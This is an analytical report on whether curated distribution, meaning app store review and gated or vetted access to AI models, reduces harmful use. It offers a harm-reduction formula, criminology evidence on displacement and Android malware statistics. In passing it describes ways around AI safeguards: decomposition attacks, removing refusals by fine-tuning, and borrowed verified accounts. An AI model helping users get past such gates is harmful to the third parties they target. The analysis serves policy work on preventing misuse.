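# Does Curated Distribution Reduce Harmful Uses of AI?

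## Curated distribution of apps and of AI models

In curated distribution, an intermediary decides which products or users to admit and can remove them later. App stores are the best-known case. Apple's App Store and Google's store for Android phones, now Google Play, both opened in 2008. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counted 2,172,472 apps in its store. Some AI developers now distribute their most capable models in a similar way. They keep the model on their own computers and give access to it, or to its more dangerous abilities, only to customers who have passed some check. The checks burden people who mean no harm. Whether they prevent enough harm to justify that burden is an empirical question, and app stores have a much longer record to examine than AI developers do.

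### From submission to removal

Developer verification checks who publishes an app without reviewing what the app does. Since 2023, Google has required proof of identity for the developer account needed to publish on Google Play. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares developer verification to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. If a fraudster publishes an app that looks like a bank's and copies the passwords people type into it, verification won't reveal the theft, but it will make it harder for the fraudster to return under another name once Google has caught them.

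Next, the stores review apps before publishing them. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its human reviewers use generative AI to find malicious patterns. Apple also reviews every app, and in 2025 it rejected 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions, about 23%. The most common ground was "performance", with 1,354,418 rejections, while only 151,159 were for "safety" (one submission can fail on several grounds). The safety figure is not an exact count of dangerous apps, because Apple files its rule against copycats under "design", and the fake bank app might well be counted there.

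If an app gets past the first two controls, a third operates on the phone. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, looks for what Google calls potentially harmful applications, meaning apps that could put users, their data or their devices at risk, such as spyware and phishing apps. According to Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019), Play Protect scans every app on the device, whatever its source, then warns the owner or in some cases disables the app. At that time, owners could dismiss a warning and would then get no more warnings about that app. Google has since made Play Protect block some installations outright when an app from a web browser or a messaging service requests permissions that fraudsters often abuse. It has also stopped owners from switching Play Protect off during a phone call, because scammers talk their victims through doing so.

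The last controls are removing the app and banning the developer's account. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. Of these, it cited fraud for 90,608 and removed 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps, which has little to do with crime. It also terminated 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. Developers lodged 26,305 appeals against app removals, and Apple restored only 423 apps.

### Sideloading and other stores

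All this applies to a fraudster who goes through the official store. The alternative is sideloading, which means installing an app from outside that store, for instance from a link in a text message. Other stores, such as Samsung's Galaxy Store, have their own rules.

Android and iOS differ most in how freely users can install apps from outside official stores. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the freedom to install anything from anywhere as something Android has always sold itself on and iPhone users don't really have. SecurityBrief UK reports that in a single month Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps that came from neither the App Store nor an alternative marketplace it had approved. Even where Apple has had to accept other marketplaces, as in the European Union, it still checks apps itself through a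 process it calls notarization. According to iDrop News' *Google’s New Scheme to Force Android Developers to Verify Their Identity*, Apple's check extends to an app's content, whereas Google's new one covers only the publisher's identity.

The new check extends developer verification beyond Google Play. It took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It goes global from January 2027, starting with seven app distributors and expanding over several months to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government ID.

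Owners can still install an unregistered app, but the process is slow. Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps: find a setting in the developer options, confirm that nobody is applying pressure, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, then return and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The wait is presumably meant to thwart phone scams, since few callers can keep a victim on the line for a day. Developers can also use ADB, a tool that installs apps from a computer. Android is therefore moving towards an identity check almost everywhere, with Google reviewing content only in its own store. On the iPhone, Apple checks content nearly everywhere.

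### Ways to release an AI model

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has set. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the main choice in a release is whether the developer shares the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the work of the researcher Solaiman, who describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with the developer giving up some control at each step towards openness. Five points on this gradient matter here.

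| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing after the download | Nothing |
| Public hosted service with usage rules | Anyone who opens an account | Requests and answers, by account | An account, or the whole model |
| Hosted service with identity checks | People and firms that prove who they are | The same, tied to a real person or firm | The same, and a banned user has more trouble returning |
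| Trusted access programme | Vetted applicants with an approved purpose | The same, plus the declared purpose | The extra capabilities alone, or the account |
| No release | The developer's own staff | All use, short of theft | All access, short of theft |

Models of the first kind are called open-weight models. Most are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses by releasing the weights. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or trace an incident to a user. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Users can remove the built-in refusals by fine-tuning (training the model a little further), and one person who does so can share the result with everyone else. Release is also irreversible,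 whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Some members of the team work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate these problems. The paper also says that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and alter that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

A public hosted service reverses most of this, because the model file stays with the developer and users send requests over the internet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It can also close accounts. This control is still far from complete. Users find ways around refusals, the developer sees requests but often not what users do with the answers, and rivals can train weaker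 models on the outputs, which is called distillation. If an account requires only an email address, a user can also easily replace one that has been closed.

Identity checks address that last weakness. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a person to photograph a government-issued ID and says they may also have to take a selfie. A business may have to supply registration or tax records, and each individual can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails keeps their existing access but can't use the products that require verification. As with apps, the check establishes an applicant's identity but not their intentions.

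Trusted access programmes try to judge intent by vetting the person making a request. A request to find vulnerabilities in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or from someone about to attack it, so a developer that judges requests by their text alone must either refuse many defenders or help some attackers. Applicants to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity, describe their work, and the company decides what to unlock. Individuals must protect their accounts with a physical security key, nobody may resell or share access, and approval does not by itself bring "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company keeps no record of a customer's requests. The extra capability can be large. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test in which a model for the higher tier completed 95.0% of advanced hacking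 requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model it was built on.

Identity checks and trusted access programmes are both forms of gated access, in which the developer hosts the model and grants access only to users who meet conditions. Some proposals do not fit neatly into one row of the table. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the weights of some frontier models. The developer would know who received a copy but would have no technical means of seeing how they used it or getting it back.

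### Harm averted

The effect of curated distribution is how much less harm occurs with it than would occur without it, counting any harm that offenders cause by other means. The alternative must be specified, because a trusted access programme may look very effective compared with releasing the same model's weights, but much less effective compared with a public hosted service that already refuses most dangerous requests.

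Take the people who would misuse a given model if there were no gate, and all the harm they would do with it. Let *s* be the share of that harm whose authors the gate keeps out. Some of them give up. Let *d* be the share (again by harm) who carry on by another route, which is displacement, and let *q* be substitute quality: how much harm they can do with the next best available model, as a fraction of what the gated one would allow. The proportional reduction in harm is then

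*R* = *s* × (1 − *d* × *q*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate prevents 80% of misuse on the developer's model, three quarters of the people it blocks switch to another model, and that model is 70% as useful to them. Harm then falls by 0.8 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.7), or 38%. A developer that counted only the people it turned away would report an 80% reduction.

The calculation also depends on time, because substitutes improve. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability. In his mathematical model, the chance that a group still has no adequate substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. For sophisticated adversaries he uses an illustrative λ of 0.95 a year, which leaves 39% of them without a substitute after one year and 15% after two. For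 opportunists, who make little effort, λ may be close to zero, and the gate then withholds nearly the full capability for as long as it is in place. The mathematical model treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, so it omits the partial substitutes that *q* describes. Still, it shows that a single figure cannot represent all misusers. It also applies to defenders, whom a gate can delay as well.

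Companies usually publish counts of blocked attempts, such as apps rejected, installations stopped and accounts banned, which don't measure any of these quantities. Google kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps off Play in 2024 and credited its investments in safety. When the number fell to 1.75 million in 2025, Google took this as a sign that its protections were discouraging bad actors. That may be right, but the count would also fall if reviewers missed more apps or if fraudsters had moved to direct downloads, and Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play that year. Repeated attempts also inflate some counts. The 266 million risky installations that Google blocked in 2025 involved 872,000 different apps, and a person who tries to install the same app five times adds five to the installation count but would have been only one victim.

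OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help planning a covert online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI later banned the account. Enforcement statistics would count this as one refusal and one ban, even though the campaign ran anyway. The campaign did little damage. The most-viewed image that OpenAI's investigators found on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and the YouTube videos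 had single-digit audiences. Perhaps ChatGPT would have made the campaign more effective, but nobody can tell from the refusal. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could see the plan and the progress report, which the developer of a downloaded model would not have seen.

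## How far app store results carry over to AI access

App review screens suppliers to protect users, while access controls on an AI model screen users to protect third parties, such as the company whose network a customer wants to break into. This changes who cooperates with the check. Phone owners don't want a fake bank app, so they will mostly leave a scanner running and heed its warnings. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a break-in will look for a way past every check, and the eventual victim has no chance to object.

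A fraudster whose app Google rejects can put it on a website, but must then persuade each victim to leave the store, download the file and click through the warnings, which many won't do. Someone whom an AI developer turns away needs no victim's help to switch to another model, and may only have to make the effort once. So even an accurate measurement of how much curated distribution reduces malware probably overstates how much gated access can reduce AI misuse.

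The harm from a mistaken approval is harder to compare. A malicious app can reach thousands of phones before the store removes it, while wrongly admitting an AI customer gives access to only one person, who may then attack thousands of machines.

### The controls, pair by pair

| App store control | AI counterpart | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer verification | Customer identity checks | A banned offender has more trouble returning | The value of a lasting identity to the person checked |
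| App review | Review of uploaded models and add-ons | Most of it, since both screen suppliers | Any protection against a user who means harm |
| Device scanning | Monitoring of prompts and outputs | A second chance to catch what the entry check missed | Coverage of products from outside the official channel |
| App removal | Account bans | An end to further use through that channel | Protection of everyone at once |
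| Sideloading | Open-weight models | A way round the controls, with some friction | The platform owner's power to add friction |

Identity checks constrain app developers more than AI customers. A developer who wants to build an audience needs an identity that lasts for months, but someone misusing AI may need an account only for an afternoon and can borrow or buy a verified one. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the one-time cost of commercial identity verification at under $2 per user, and expects it mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. For riskier knowledge, Wybitul would ask for existing credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. Google does not review a statement of intended use when it verifies app developers, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could review one from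 their users, much as universities review research that could serve harmful ends.

The closest counterparts to app review are on model-sharing sites and in shops for add-ons that give AI assistants new abilities, where the platform also checks uploads to protect the people who download them. Evidence from app stores should apply there with little adjustment, except that models are harder to check. Reviewers can analyse an app's code, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Even if every upload were safe for the person downloading it, these checks would not stop a customer from using a well-made model to write phishing emails.

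Play Protect still helps phone owners who have sideloaded apps, but an AI developer can monitor only its own service. Even there, people can rephrase their requests to avoid detection. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a request that the model would refuse into a series of innocuous questions. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe the same problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Each step can look harmless even when the whole task is an attack. Malware authors also disguise their code, but it eventually has to run on the phone, where a scanner may detect it. With AI misuse, the harmful step often happens where the developer can't observe it.

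Removing an app from a store is also more powerful than banning a user from an AI service. Once a store removes a malicious app, nobody else can install it there, and Play Protect can disable copies already on phones. A ban stops one person from getting more answers, but that person keeps all the answers the AI has already given.

Open-weight models resemble sideloaded apps in that both take some effort to use. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that anyone can use these models in theory, but that hardware restricts local users to small ones, which are typically weaker than the best hosted models. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model for which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 specialised chips. But a misuser with enough money can buy the hardware, and a misuser can also rent access from a company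 that hosts the model. An AI developer such as OpenAI also can't delay people from downloading a competitor's model, whereas Google can make Android owners wait 24 hours before they install an unregistered app.

### A formula for the reduction in misuse

The earlier formula, *R* = *s* × (1 − *d* × *q*), measured the reduction against the harm people would do with one particular model. A judgement about policy needs a wider base, such as all AI-assisted hacking, because some of that hacking would never have involved the gated model. Call this total harm *H*, assuming that the model is open to all. Four quantities then matter, each weighted by harm:

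- *m* is the share of misuse that would run through the model if it were open to all.
- *b* is the share of that misuse that the gate stops, net of stolen access. If a gate turns away 85% but thieves and account sellers restore 5 percentage points, *b* is 0.8.
- *d* is the share of blocked misusers who switch to something else.
- *q* is substitute quality, as before.

With the gate in place, harm comes from people who would have used other models anyway, (1 − *m*)*H*; from people who get through the gate, *m*(1 − *b*)*H*; and from people who switch after the gate blocks them, *m* × *b* × *d* × *q* × *H*. Adding these up, subtracting the sum from *H* and dividing by *H* gives

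reduction = *m* × *b* × (1 − *d* × *q*).

Take a toy case in which all the misuse would run through the model (*m* = 1), the gate stops 80% of it, 70% of those blocked switch, and the substitute is 60% as good. The reduction is 0.8 × (1 − 0.42), or about 46%. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Toy case with one change | Reduction |
|---|---|
| No change | 46% |
| Perfect gate (*b* = 1) | 58% |
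| Half the misuse would have used other models anyway (*m* = 0.5) | 23% |
| Everyone blocked switches (*d* = 1) | 32% |
| The substitute is just as good (*q* = 1) | 24% |

Making the gate perfect adds 12 points, while a perfect substitute subtracts 22. If *d* and *q* both reach 1, the bracketed term is zero and the gate prevents nothing, however well the developer runs it. If only one of them reaches 1, the gate still has some benefit.

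One easy mistake in applying the formula is to average *q* over all blocked misusers instead of only those who switch. Suppose half the blocked harm would have come from professionals, who all switch and find a substitute 90% as good, and half from amateurs, 40% of whom switch to something only 30% as useful to them. The plain averages across the two groups are still 0.7 for switching and 0.6 for *q*, which would imply that 42% of the blocked harm returns. The correct figure is 51%, so the reduction in harm is 39% rather than 46%.

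*q* can also exceed 1. If the alternative to gating is a public hosted service with refusals and monitoring, an open-weight model with its refusals removed could serve some misusers better than that service would have. The gate increases harm if *d* × *q* exceeds 1. Criminologists call a shift to something worse "malign displacement".

Good measurements of substitute quality are scarce. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to open releases, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

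### What criminology has found about displacement

Criminologists have studied switching for decades, but mostly among offenders who have to turn up in person. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular offence harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations included more than 570 examinations of whether crime had moved, known as displacement, and 26% of them showed that it had. In 27%, crime fell among places, times or targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

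Someone who misuses AI and switches models is changing tools, which criminologists would call tactical displacement. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that only 49 of the examinations it covers looked for tactical displacement, and that they found it 22% of the time. Nearly half of all the examinations looked for crime moving from one place to another.

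The 26% figure measures how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved, so it shouldn't be used as *d* in the formula. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, that many of the studies had weak designs, and that most didn't allow a comparison between the crime displaced and the crime prevented. Thirteen studies did allow that comparison for displacement between places. Where crime moved in those studies, less was displaced on average than was prevented. That suggests *d* × *q* is below 1, but doesn't show how far below.

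Later reviews used stronger methods and came to similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) identified 44 eligible studies, 16 of which had figures for a treated area, a nearby area where crime might move, and a control area. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. Nearby areas tended to benefit too, but the change there wasn't statistically significant. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 quasi-experimental studies of interventions across larger areas and again found that displacement was uncommon.

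Part of the explanation is that many offenders aren't motivated enough to go to more trouble. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing an offence. Offenders also prefer places and methods they know. The closest case to an AI gate may be Sweden's new identification procedures, which greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to the other offences the researchers studied.

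Casual offenders presumably have the same temperament when they misuse AI, but distance and unfamiliarity do much less to discourage them from switching tools, because another chatbot is a browser tab away and works in much the same way. Displacement is also hard to detect. The Center warns that researchers can miss it when offenders move to jurisdictions that supply no data, and the same problem arises when someone switches to an open-weight model on a private computer.

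Yang (2008), *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, provides a counterexample from commercial crime. It studied a customs reform in the Philippines that increased enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties. The reform applied only to shipments from some countries, so shipments from elsewhere could serve as a control group. Use of the targeted method fell, but importers switched to another method so much that Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance hadn't changed. In the formula's terms, *d* × *q* may have been close to 1.

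Displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. Yang interprets this as a sign of fixed costs, since learning a new method of evasion takes about as much effort whether the importer uses it on one container or a hundred. The same logic applies to someone who has to set up an open-weight model. If a misuser would gain *V* from the gated model and *qV* from the substitute, and the fixed cost of switching is *F*, then switching is worthwhile when *qV* is greater than *F*. So *d* depends on *q*. As substitutes improve and become easier to set up, more people switch and each of them does more harm, so the gate's effect may shrink faster than a forecast based on *q* alone would predict.

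Diffusion could help in the other direction, because someone banned by one developer might assume that every AI company is watching and give up on all of them. This effect, which the formula leaves out, would reduce the harm done through other models, including the part, (1 − *m*)*H*, that the gate doesn't directly affect. But an offender can test that assumption in a minute by asking another model, so it would be unwise to count on a large effect.

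### Shaping access by user

Differential access means deciding who gets a capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Its advocates generally favour tighter restrictions on more dangerous models. Developers would promote weak models to everyone and give stronger ones to vetted defenders. For the most dangerous models, they might share only the results, such as a list of flaws to fix.

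Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that managed access gives computer security defenders more time. Attackers have direct incentives to use AI and few barriers to doing so, while many defenders lack money, expertise or trust in the tools. The two authors expect the capabilities to spread despite the restriction, through routes that include theft of the weights, distillation and unauthorised access.

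Wybitul's argument is about the quality of refusals. If a developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and some gain an answer. Stopping decomposition attacks burdens honest users more, because the developer must also require verification for some answers that are now available without it. Wybitul estimates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. It would still exclude some legitimate researchers, because some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, and it would link sensitive questions to users' real names.

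The formula captures only part of this case, because it counts the harm that blocked misusers fail to do and omits the flaws that defenders repair in the meantime. Those repairs would protect against attackers using any model, even if *d* and *q* were both 1. But the defenders have to finish in time. Commey's mathematical model gives the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly:

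*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it works about 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would raise that only to 11.1%. The slow case is plausible because, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out, hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day and often can't stop to install every repair.

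Zhuo and colleagues take the opposing view. They expect access controls to "fall apart" as capable models spread, because the controls cannot restrict open weights and outsiders may copy or rebuild even a gated model. In the formula, leaks reduce *b*, while open releases and imitations raise *d* and *q*. Their conclusion holds only in the limit, when nearly everyone switches to an alternative that is nearly as good.

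Whether that happens depends on the offender. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind a skilled criminal who wants money, is short of labour and attacks thousands of targets at once. This criminal loses very little when an attack fails, so a weaker model that succeeds less often may be almost as profitable, which would make *q* high. Yang's importers suggest that *d* is also high when money is at stake. If both are 0.95, a gate that stops 80% of misuse reduces harm by only 8%. The argument is much weaker for opportunists. If 30% of them switch and the substitute is 60% as good, the same gate reduces harm by 66%. Zhuo and colleagues also rely on access control themselves. They want developers to build AI agents that can hack, confine them to audited test networks, and pass on what the agents learn only to defensive systems, which makes little sense unless restrictions hold for at least some time.

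Another objection is that restricting access also excludes people who mean no harm. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, none of them African. The paper cites the builders' expectation that equivalent models would spread within six to twelve months, and argues that attackers would then benefit before poorly funded defenders did. If so, early access protects the selected organisations but leaves others unprepared for these attackers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) prefers broader access based on identity and trust, and cites OpenAI's programme, which has grown to thousands of verified individuals. Broader access lets more defenders take part but also creates more accounts to steal, so *b* probably falls.

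Commey compares gating with the alternatives by running the mathematical model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access came out best in 18.3% of them, a head start for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, and immediate release of the weights with built-in safeguards in 43.6%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities, so how they change with the assumptions is more informative than their size. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share fell only from 25.3% with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% with the fastest. In this model, the case for a permanent gate depends more on how much harm casual misusers would do than on how quickly experts find a way round it.

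## Malware rates in official stores, other stores and direct downloads

Antivirus software on a phone can record each app and the program that installed it, so researchers can compare distribution channels by what people install. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) makes this comparison using records from 12 million Android devices whose owners had agreed to share data with a security company. The records cover 7.9 million apps and run from June to September 2019.

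An app counted as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of such engines. Unwanted apps include malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, and milder nuisances, such as aggressive adware. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app. In the table, the detection ratio is the share of apps installed through a channel that were unwanted.

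| Channel | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Detection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and copying from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Files installed by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

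Google Play had the lowest detection ratio of the large channels but still delivered two thirds of the unwanted installs, because it delivered most installs overall. The share for web browsers is probably too low. The records may count a file downloaded in a browser and opened later as a manual install, and the researchers could not tell where manually installed files came from.

The alternative markets include more than a hundred stores, and their detection ratios vary widely. Amazon's store had a ratio of 0.7% and the Chinese phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%, both close to Google Play's. The Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5% and Huawei's store 11.7%.

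The researchers had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as clean, so the true rates are probably higher. Their sample over-represents North America, Europe and Japan, and everyone in it had installed antivirus software.

### Five times as risky, or about twice

Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative markets as five times riskier than Play, which is roughly the ratio of 3.2% to 0.6%. The shares of installs give a smaller multiple of about 2.4. Alternative markets accounted for 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted installs, or 1.82 times their proportionate share. Play accounted for 87.2% of all installs and 67.5% of unwanted installs, or 0.77 times its share.

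The gap seems to arise because the detection ratio counts distinct app files, whereas the shares count installations. A file on a million phones counts once in the ratio and a million times in the shares. If the detection ratios in the table were rates per installation, weighting them by each channel's share of installs would give an overall ratio of about 0.75%, but the paper reports 1.6%. Averaging over good and bad markets does not explain the gap, because the detection ratio pools all the markets.

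Counting files makes a channel look worse if its malware comes in many versions. One alternative market's own app existed in 17,466 versions, which the researchers suspect was a way to evade detection. Counting files can also hide a single bad app that reaches many people. The malware family Necro appeared on 680,000 of the devices but in only 985 files, and CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, was one of the apps known to have carried it.

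Harm depends more on how many phones an app reaches than on how many versions it has, so 2.4 is the better multiple here. It isn't very precise. It rests on the 24% of installs for which the researchers could confirm the installing program's identity. Their figures for all 1.7 billion installs, which may include some by programs posing as other installers, imply a multiple of 3.6.

### The attributable share

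A risky channel's attributable share measures how much harm it adds. It is the part of all harm that would disappear if the channel were as safe as the official one. Unlike a multiple of the official channel's malware rate, it accounts for how many people use the channel, so a very dangerous channel that hardly anyone uses has a small share.

If the alternative markets had matched Play's rate of unwanted installs, their 5.7% of installs would have brought 5.7 × 0.774 = 4.4% of the actual number of unwanted installs instead of 10.4%, so the total would have been 6% lower. The reduction is almost the same, 5.8%, in the data on all 1.7 billion installs, because the alternative markets' rate is a higher multiple of Play's there but their share of installs is smaller.

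Manual installs matter more than other stores. They brought in 10.5% of the unwanted total. At Play's rate, they would have brought in only 0.5% of that total, a reduction of 10%. If other stores had also matched Play, the total would have fallen by about 16%. If every channel had matched Play, it would have fallen by about 23%, but some of that reduction comes from backups and manufacturers' software, which a rule on sideloading would not affect.

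The 6% and 16% figures measure only what people would gain if the smaller channels rose to Play's standard. They leave out the benefit people already get from installing most apps through Play. If Play had been as bad as the alternative markets, it would have delivered 159 unwanted installs, instead of 67.5, for every 100 that phones actually received from all sources. The total would have been about 192, so by this comparison Play's better record prevented 48% of the unwanted installs that would otherwise have occurred.

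The 48% assumes that Play's controls caused the whole difference between the two rates. But most alternative markets probably review apps to some extent, so having no curation at all might be worse than this comparison suggests. The case with no curation is closer to what an AI developer faces when deciding whether to gate a popular model, because that decision sets the rules for the main channel.

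### Eight times, 23 times, 90 times

Google has published much larger multiples. In 2018, 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play had a potentially harmful application, compared with 0.68% of devices that had installed apps from elsewhere. Google rounded this to eight times. Its report on that year also gives rates per installation of 0.04% on Play and 0.92% outside it, which is 23 times as high.

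Both measures are reasonable, but comparing devices mixes the two channels, because a phone whose owner sideloads one app may have fifty others from Play. Someone who sideloaded a harmless game and then got malware from Play would count as a victim in the sideloading group.

The multiple also depends heavily on what counts as harmful. In 2018 Google began to include click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements. The victims are mainly advertisers. Click fraud made up more than half of the harmful installs from Play but only 13% of those from elsewhere, so including it halved the multiple. Without it, the rates would have been 0.017% for Play and about 0.80% for elsewhere, and the multiple would have been 47.

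Google's device figures also imply a far higher attributable share. They show that 0.45% of all devices had a harmful app. If every device had matched the Play-only group's rate, 82% fewer would have had one. The two groups' rates average out to 0.45% only if about 62% of devices had apps from outside Play, which seems high if that group consists of people who chose to sideload.

One possible reason is malware preinstalled on phones. The most common harmful apps from outside Play were backdoors, which made up 28% of harmful installs, and Google attributes their spread to a family called Chamois. Some manufacturers did not scan their software carefully and sold phones with Chamois already installed, which then downloaded other apps in the background. Those phones may count as having installed apps from outside Play, although their owners never sideloaded anything. The 82% is therefore at best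 an upper limit on what sideloading adds, and the 16% from the antivirus records is a better guide.

The latest figure is from Forsythe (2026), who reports in *Android developer verification* that Google found "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play", compared with over 50 times in 2025. Forsythe is a product director at Google, and the post promotes developer verification, a policy that the figure supports. He does not explain what Google counted as malware, over what period, or whether the multiple compares totals, rates per installation or numbers of distinct files.

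The multiple could have risen from 50 to 90 without sideloading becoming more dangerous. If the harmful share of Play installs fell from 0.04% to 0.02% and the share for sideloaded installs stayed the same, the multiple would double, although the risk to Play users would have fallen by only two installs in ten thousand.

Even a correct multiple of 90 would leave the attributable share open. If a share *p* of installs goes through the risky channel and each is *k* times as likely to be harmful, the attributable share is

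*p*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)).

With *k* = 90, this is 8% if one install in a thousand is sideloaded, 47% if one in a hundred is, and 82% if one in twenty is. No one can tell how much malware Google's new rules might prevent unless Google also publishes *p*.

Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021), written to oppose laws that would force the company to allow sideloading, states that Android devices had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than iPhones. This is Apple's best-known figure, and it comes from reports by the network equipment maker Nokia. It compares two kinds of phone rather than sources of apps, and the phones differ in many other ways besides sideloading, including who makes them and how quickly they receive security updates.

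Apple also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the larger number of Android phones. Kotzias and colleagues put Android at 75% of mobile devices. If nearly all the rest were iPhones and Apple compared total infections, Android devices would have, on average, only 5 to 16 times as many infections as iPhones. Google's figures suggest that sideloading couldn't explain the top of that range, because infections would fall by a factor of less than six if every Android device had the same rate as those that only install apps from Google Play.

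Apple adds that over 99% of known mobile malware originates in third-party stores. This looks incompatible with Play's 67% of unwanted installs, but both could be true if the first figure counts distinct pieces of malware and the second counts installations. The same antivirus records can produce a multiple below 1 or close to 20, depending on the comparison:

| Source | Comparison | What it counts | Multiple |
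|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues | All other channels and Play | Total unwanted installs | 0.5 |
| Kotzias and colleagues | Alternative markets and Play | Unwanted share of installs | 2.4 |
| Kotzias and colleagues | Alternative markets and Play | Unwanted share of distinct files | 5.3 |
| Kotzias and colleagues | Files installed by hand and Play | Unwanted share of installs | 19 |
| Google, 2018 | Other devices and Play-only devices | Devices with a harmful app | 8 |
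| Google, 2018 | Outside Play and Play | Harmful share of installs | 23 |
| Apple | Android and iPhone | Infections | 15 to 47 |
| Forsythe | Sideloaded sources and Play | Not stated | Over 90 |

### Comparing like with like

People who install apps from outside the Play store differ from those who don't. Some want pirated games, and others want tools that switch off Android's protections. Such tools made up four of the ten most common harmful apps in the United States in Google's 2018 data. Kotzias and colleagues also suspect that some people who install files by hand know what they are getting. If Google blocked installs from outside the store, these people would not necessarily become typical Play customers, so a simple comparison of malware rates probably overstates how much the store would protect them.

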